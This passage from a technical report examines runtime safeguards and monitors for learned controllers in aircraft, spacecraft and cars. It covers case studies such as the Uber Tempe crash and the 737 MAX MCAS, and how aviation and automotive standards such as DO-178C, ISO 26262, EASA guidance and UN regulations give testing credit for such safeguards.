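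The team deliberately trained networks badly to produce failures. They trained one network only on morning images and tested it on taxiing at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. The safeguard intervened in both demonstrations. Badly trained networks are useful for fault injection because their mistakes probably resemble those of a real network more closely than random faults would. Cofer does not report how many runs the team made or how many interventions were unnecessary, so the demonstrations do not establish the safeguard's coverage.

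Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. They could for taxiing, because satellite navigation and a runway map are enough to locate the aircraft, but these would not detect a pedestrian in front of a car.

### A learned controller in orbit

Developers of autonomous spacecraft have few opportunities to test in orbit. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, from October 2026, describes a "trust gap" in which operators do not trust a controller that has had little testing, and their distrust keeps it from being tested more.

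One partial remedy is to use drones instead of spacecraft. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues did this in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), using neural networks trained to inspect another spacecraft and a safeguard that enforced limits on position and velocity. Drones never follow their commands exactly, and the change of scale magnifies their errors. If one metre in the laboratory represents a kilometre in space, an error of one centimetre becomes ten metres. The controller and the safeguard therefore have to handle much more noise than in an ideal simulation.

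The October 2026 study followed one learned controller through to its use in orbit. The controller was a neural network that chose which way to point a 6U CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a large shoebox. It had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simulations with a textbook model. They then ran ten tests with the network on the satellite's type of processor, connected to a more detailed simulation, and eight more that included the hardware that controls the satellite's orientation. The processor tests showed that the network issued commands too often for the satellite to settle between them. They also revealed an error in how the software calculated those commands.

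In orbit, the network kept the sensor far enough from the Sun throughout the test. After about 1,250 seconds, the sensor was no longer within 30 degrees of the target, because the Sun had come close to the target direction and the network had turned the sensor away.

A monitor called BetterNet predicts the network's performance from its internal signals. When the team applied it to the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the sensor went outside the 30-degree limit. This much warning is useful, but one event is too few to estimate how often the monitor would miss a failure or raise a false alarm.

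The flight shows that a learned controller can stay within a limit in one test, but not what a safeguard contributed, because the study leaves its safeguard results to a later publication.

The flight results closely matched the simulations and the hardware tests. The satellite's orientation was usually within five degrees of the prediction, with larger differences after big turns. The team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. They acknowledge that nobody could have known those conditions precisely enough beforehand to forecast the flight exactly.

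They now recommend a shorter test programme that uses cheap simulations for most of the work and hardware tests only for high-risk scenarios or final designs. This could save a lot of expensive testing. However, their argument is that ground tests predicted the flight well, which would apply equally if the satellite had no safeguard.

### Fewer accidents, but not necessarily fewer tests

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has the longest record of any safeguard that takes control of a fighter aircraft. Singletary and colleagues describe collisions with the ground as the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents, partly because hard turns can make pilots lose consciousness. When the system predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

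The US Air Force began installing the system on its F-16s in 2014 and by the early 2020s had credited it with saving more than ten pilots. One was a trainee who lost consciousness over Arizona in 2016; the system pulled his aircraft out of a dive.

These rescues are strong evidence that the system prevents deaths, but weaker evidence about its coverage, because there have been so few demands. Twelve rescues without a miss would show with 95% confidence only that the system misses fewer than about 22% of demands. The premises are also unusually easy to support, because the system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain that does not move.

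Automatic emergency braking in cars has a far larger record. In 2017, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found that cars with the system hit the vehicle in front about half as often as the same models without it. In January 2025, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator reported a reduction in these crashes of 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023.

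The results for pedestrians are less favourable. A 2022 study by the same institute found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no reduction on unlit roads at night. A developer who used the overall figure for a car that drives mostly on unlit roads at night would greatly overestimate how much its safeguard reduces pedestrian crashes.

Halving the number of crashes is a major benefit, but it would save an autonomous car little testing. Suppose the braking system prevents half of the harm the primary controller would cause, and the car is allowed to cause harm in at most one scenario in a million. The controller is then allowed two dangerous failures in a million scenarios. Showing that it meets this limit takes 1.5 million failure-free runs instead of 3 million.

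Even that saving assumes that the measured benefit carries over to a different driver. The statistics describe human drivers, who often hit the car in front because they were not looking. A learned controller does not get distracted, but it may miss a vehicle with an unusual shape, which the braking system may also find hard to detect. As with the five versions of one controller that Terrosi and colleagues tested, coverage depends on both the driver and the safeguard.

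### The safeguard that waited

The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had two possible automatic safeguards, but neither prevented the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board explained why in its 2019 report.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled that system whenever the experimental software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

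Uber's software could also brake, but its designers were worried about false alarms, so it waited one second after detecting an emergency to check the danger or let the human operator take over. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 18 metres in that time. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after the wait, the software sounded a warning and slowed the car only gradually. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, so the operator, who had been looking at her phone, was warned 0.2 seconds before it.

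The one-second wait reduced needless interventions, but it left the safeguard unable to intervene in time. A proof of safety would have had to count this second as part of the safeguard's delay, so the car would have had to start reacting much earlier. Uber relied on the operator, without good evidence that a person who had watched the car drive itself for hours would react within a second. After the crash, Uber removed the wait and left Volvo's braking system on.

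### The intervention that caused the crash

An automatic system can also cause an accident by acting when nothing is wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS pushed the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the airflow seemed too steep. Human pilots were flying, so MCAS was not a safeguard for an autonomous system, but it overrode their commands in much the same way as one would.

The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. In its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash of October 2018, Indonesia's transport safety committee found that the sensor in use gave readings 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to raise it. All 189 people on board died. A faulty reading triggered MCAS again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people.

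Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it within seconds. The Indonesian investigators found that this did not match what happened in the cockpit, where the pilots had to deal with several warnings at once. The design had two weak premises: that the sensor was correct, and that the pilots would quickly correct any mistake.

MCAS shows that the earlier formula for harm needs another term:

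P(harm) = P(demand) × P(miss, given a demand) + P(harm caused by a needless intervention).

The new term can cancel the reduction in testing. Suppose again that the car is allowed to cause harm in at most one scenario in a million. Even if the safeguard never misses a demand, the developer must show that its needless interventions cause harm less often than that. Showing this by random testing alone takes about 3 million runs, as many as testing a car without a safeguard.

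Developers can avoid most of these runs by limiting what a mistaken intervention can do. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Engineers can check these limits by analysis and by feeding in false sensor readings, which takes far fewer tests than waiting for a sensor to fail.

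### Checks on learned planners in current cars

Companies that use learned planners say they also check them independently. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, wrote in December 2025 that an onboard layer validates the trajectories its AI model generates. In January 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia said that in the software it supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a learned system does most of the driving while a conventional safety program runs in parallel as a guardrail.

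The companies' own accounts suggest that the basic idea of Simplex has reached commercial cars, but they do not include the assumptions that a proof would need or the share of dangerous plans that the checks miss. Waymo publishes crash rates, but these describe the car as a whole, so a low rate may mean that the planner rarely makes a dangerous plan or that the check catches many of them. To work out how many tests a new planner needs, an outsider would have to know how often the check rejected the old planner's commands and how often it missed commands it should have rejected.

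## What credit do standards and regulators give for a safeguard?

A regulator can demand figures that outsiders lack, such as how often a safeguard missed a dangerous command. It must then decide how much less evidence to accept about the primary controller. Engineers call this reduction "credit". Aviation and car standards grant it through assurance levels, which set how strictly developers must specify, check and test a component. The worse the harm a component could cause, the higher its level. If an independent safeguard would contain the component's failures, the component may move to a lower level, but the safeguard must then meet the stricter requirements.

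The documents that cover credit for safeguards differ in legal force. A manufacturer must obey binding rules to sell or operate its product. Industry bodies write voluntary standards, which matter most when a regulator accepts them as a way to comply with a binding rule. Guidance explains what an authority expects or recommends but creates no duties of its own.

### Moving duties between two parts of an aircraft

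ARP4754B (2023), a voluntary standard from the engineering society SAE, covers the development of aircraft systems. Together with its companion ARP4761A, it assigns levels from A to E according to the worst effect of a failure. Another voluntary standard, DO-178C, lists what developers of aviation software must achieve at each level. US and European authorities accept DO-178C as a way to comply with their binding airworthiness rules.

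| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Objectives needing an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

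Suppose a drone's safeguard takes over if the drone is near a boundary and heading towards it, or if the drone loses its position signal. Level C requires the tests to run the takeover statement, which one test that triggers a takeover can do. Level B also requires a test in which the safeguard does not take over. Level A requires at least four tests to show that each of the three conditions can change the decision by itself.

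These requirements suit a short program with explicit decisions. A neural network's code performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input, so testing it on a single image may run nearly every statement but show very little about what the network will output for the next image. From level C upwards, developers must also check the source code against detailed requirements, but a network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers set in training. A lower level is therefore especially attractive for a learned component.

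ARP4754B and its companion allow lower levels if a dangerous outcome requires errors in two independent functions. For a catastrophic outcome, developers can assign level A to one function and at least level C to the other, or level B to both. For a hazardous outcome, they can assign level B to one and level D to the other, or level C to both. Each function must also have the level that matches the worst outcome it can cause by itself.

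Suppose a drone's learned controller could fly it out of its permitted airspace, and the authority classifies this as hazardous. The developer adds an independent safeguard that turns the drone back, and the authority agrees that a controller error would then have only a minor effect. The duties would shift as follows.

| Duty | Controller alone | Controller with safeguard | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
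| Level | B | D | B |
| Objectives | 69 | 26 | 69 |
| Objectives needing an independent check | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| Exercise every decision both ways | Yes | No | Yes |
| Check source code against detailed requirements | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test against overall requirements, with normal and abnormal inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The number of objectives rises from 69 to 95, but the strict ones now apply to a small program instead of a neural network. The developer still has to test the controller.

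The credit shrinks if the safeguard's intervention causes harm. If the safeguard can only land the drone by parachute, and the authority classifies such a landing as major, the controller needs level C and must meet 62 objectives, only seven fewer than without a safeguard. The credit is also small for catastrophic failures, because the controller cannot go below level C however good the safeguard is.

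An assurance level governs how developers build the software and check it against its requirements, not how many scenarios the drone must fly. Moving from level B to level D can therefore save a great deal of work without removing any flight tests.

### What counts as independent

The credit assumes that one mistake will not defeat both the controller and the safeguard. Under ARP4754B, functions are independent if they do not share requirements that could contain the same error, and items are independently developed if they do not share software or hardware in which the same development error could occur. A processor or position sensor that can disable both the controller and the safeguard gets no reduction. The designer has to look for whatever the two share, as with Littlewood and Rushby's common causes.

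Neogi, Young and Dill, in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* (2022), set out further conditions for safeguards in aviation. Engineers must be able to specify the safety property clearly, show that the monitor checks it correctly, and assure the monitor by conventional means. The monitor must be independent of the system it observes and have a higher assurance level than that system. The response to a violation must have the same assurance level as the monitored function, and must always keep the aircraft safe or return it to a safe state.

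Under these conditions, assigning level B to both parts would not create a safeguard in this sense, because neither part has the higher level. Neogi and colleagues also note that certification based on design-time evidence does not usually give credit for runtime assurance. The drone example therefore shows what the logic of the standards permits, but a developer would still have to persuade the authority to give that credit.

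Their own test system runs the safety functions and a small drone's commercial autopilot on separate computers. A fixed look-up table selects one of five responses, from holding position to ending the flight. They propose judging such a system by how much each response reduces the risk from each hazard. They warn against simply adding up the reductions, because a response that turns a potentially fatal accident into a less serious one may matter more than another with a larger total reduction.

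ASTM F3269, a standard that deals directly with safeguards, was first published by the standards body ASTM in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. It describes a "complex function", which developers cannot assure by the usual methods, surrounded by parts that they can: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. These parts must have the level of assurance the operation requires, while the complex function may have less. The arrangement matches the Simplex design more closely than the general rules for splitting levels do. But F3269 is voluntary, and using it does not oblige an authority to approve the aircraft or require fewer flight tests.

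### Splitting integrity levels in a car

ISO 26262, the voluntary standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from A (least strict) to D (strictest), the reverse of the order in aviation. The level depends on how severe an accident could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily people could avoid the harm. Below A is "quality management" (QM), for which ordinary development procedures are enough.

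The standard lets designers split a safety requirement between independent parts, which it calls decomposition. A level D requirement can become D and QM, C and A, or B and B. If one part performs the normal function and the other is its safeguard, the safeguard should get the higher level.

If the requirement that a car must not accelerate into an obstacle has level D, the learned planner can be assigned QM and the safeguard D. For the safeguard, the standard highly recommends the most demanding code tests, including tests of every condition within each decision. This recommendation does not apply to the planner under this requirement. The normal function can therefore lose its assurance level altogether, which the aviation rules for catastrophic failures do not allow.

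The designer writes the planner's new level as QM(D), where the D in brackets shows that the whole requirement still has level D. Developers must integrate and test the combined parts to level D, and the split does not relax the targets for random hardware failures.

For the split to be valid, each part must be able to meet the original safety requirement alone. The designer also has to analyse whether one fault could disable both parts, or whether a failure in one could spread to the other. Installing the same program on two computers is not enough, since both copies contain the same mistakes. If the safeguard depends on the planner's learned detector to find obstacles, that detector must also meet level D, which makes it subject to the strictest requirements that the split was supposed to avoid for learned components.

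Decomposition covers faults, such as a program that crashes or a processor that calculates the wrong speed. But a detector can miss a pedestrian in glare even when every part works as designed. A separate voluntary standard, ISO 21448, covers such failures and has no integrity levels to split. To follow it, developers must search for hazardous scenarios, including ones they have not thought of, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A safeguard may reduce that risk, but a QM label on the planner does not show by how much.

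### What EASA lets runtime mitigation replace

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives guidance on learned components in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue came out in March 2024. EASA asks developers to show that their data are suitable, that training was sound and that the model performs adequately on new inputs, and to provide suitable explanations of its outputs. It accepts that they may not fully achieve this, because some of a network's workings may remain opaque.

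A safeguard can make up for part of that gap. For example, a monitor could watch the output of a network that estimates an aircraft's position and switch to a conventional navigation system when the output looks wrong. This approach, which EASA calls safety risk mitigation, can compensate for partial evidence about learning and explainability, but it does not replace the safety assessment, the security assessment or the other parts of the initial analysis. The developer also has to show that the monitor and backup work.

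EASA was cautious about allowing lower assurance levels for learned components. In the concept paper, it expected to limit the use of learned components at the two highest assurance levels. It also ruled out reducing the levels of individual items inside a learned component until there was more experience. For instance, a developer could not split a learned component into two networks and use one to justify relaxing the requirements on the other. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal provisions for trustworthy AI in aviation. Under both the concept paper and the proposed provisions, a safeguard supplements the evidence from training and testing.

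### What automated cars must be tested for anyway

The European Union regulates fully automated vehicles under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. In the preamble (EUR-Lex), the Commission explains that manufacturers must supplement the performance requirements and tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk, because these systems are so complex. A safeguard's proof could be one of these documents, but the tests would still be required. In March 2026, the European Commission (2026) added specifications for automated valet parking, which approval authorities or their technical services must assess.

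The regulation's indicative limit is one death per ten million hours of operation. By the formula for failure-free runs, demonstrating this rate would take about 30 million hours without a death, or about 34 years of continuous driving by a hundred cars. The tests the regulation requires cannot establish a rate that low by themselves.

Regulators also require tests of the safeguards themselves. UN Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking, includes tests with vehicles and pedestrians. According to *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026), this regulation and two others on automated functions accept virtual tests only if physical tests validate the results.

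Even a validated simulation may not test the hardest premise in a safeguard's proof, which is that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that the consumer-rating body Euro NCAP permits idealised perception in its virtual testing procedure. The simulated car can then receive correct information about its surroundings without having to detect anything. Such a test can support the proof's braking calculation, but it doesn't show that the car will detect a pedestrian in fog.

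### The new UN regulations

Two new UN texts cover automated driving more broadly, and their status differs. The UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted one of them, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026). GTR No. 26 does not bind manufacturers directly. Each participating country must go through its own process to adopt all or part of it, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The law firm Sidley Austin, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

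The companion text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it was not yet in force in late 2026.

Both texts require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles in service. Japan's representative told a UN meeting in March that the drafts relied more on these measures than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

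According to Sidley, the draft GTR still requires manufacturers to combine simulation, track tests and real-world tests. Authorities judge whether the test environments are suitable and may ask for demonstrations or more tests. The draft sets no numerical performance limits and requires no particular technology, so it doesn't require a safeguard or specify how much testing one would save. A manufacturer would have to argue in its safety case that a proof makes testing certain scenarios unnecessary, and the authority could still ask to see those tests run.

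One requirement, that the system's driving must not cause a collision, resembles a guarantee in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, objects that an absolute ban on causing collisions doesn't account for obscured sensors, unpredictable road users and the physical limits on stopping. A safeguard's proof deals with these difficulties by stating assumptions, which need their own evidence.

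The Alliance also complains that the draft does not define "sufficient" validation, which could leave manufacturers with an open-ended duty to test. Without that definition, nobody can calculate how many tests a safeguard saves, because that depends on how many would be enough if there were no safeguard. A fixed number would not suit every system, though, because a delivery robot on a campus and a lorry on a motorway need very different tests.

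Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, worries that manufacturers could judge their own safety cases. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and Consumer Reports wants the regulator or independent experts to check the claims. In its December 2024 survey, 79% of US adults supported a "vision test" of whether autonomous vehicles detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test would check that the vehicle detects what is in its way, which a proof about braking assumes.

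The UN working papers that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for October 2026 left several questions open. The European Commission's overview of the testing rules included further work on how to test whether a safety case is suitable. Japan proposed reviewing end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce. The Netherlands proposed regulating AI through audited company procedures, which would avoid re-approving every model update. That would reduce the formal work after retraining, with or without a safeguard whose proof covers every controller.

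The UN group has also drafted guidance to help countries apply the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this guidance adds no new obligations. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing methods. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

### A guidebook that expects more tests

Military testers have a different reason to want a safeguard. Section 5.5.2 of the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), on runtime assurance, describes the safeguard as a deterministic "wrapper" that should work with any algorithm that fits its interface.

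According to the guidebook, runtime assurance "expands the testing scope" by making edge cases safe to explore. This is compatible with the argument that a safeguard narrows the test space, because a team can have more tests it can run safely but fewer it needs to run to support a claim.

A safeguard can allow more tests on a car while reducing the number needed. Suppose a test track forbids 40,000 of the 390,625 combinations in the pedestrian example because a mistake could wreck the car. A reliable safeguard might let the team run all 390,625. If the safeguard also has a proof that depends on only four parameters, the team may need just 625 combinations to check the braking model. The team can use the newly permitted tests to study how the primary controller behaves near the limit.

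The guidebook does not require a proof for these benefits, and it even allows machine learning to be used to detect anomalies. It also predicts faster test cycles and possibly smaller test teams, but does not claim that fewer scenarios will need testing.

The guidebook lists extra verification and validation among the costs, because the team has to test the wrapper too. It also describes defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time as a significant challenge.

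These are recommendations, and the guidebook is by its own description "not a directive". How much its advice reduces the testing of the finished system also depends on whether the wrapper stays in use after testing. A watchdog used only on the test range, as TACE was in its early flights, can protect the vehicle during a dangerous trial. If the vehicle later operates without the watchdog, the guarantee no longer applies, and the primary controller needs as much evidence as if the watchdog had never existed.
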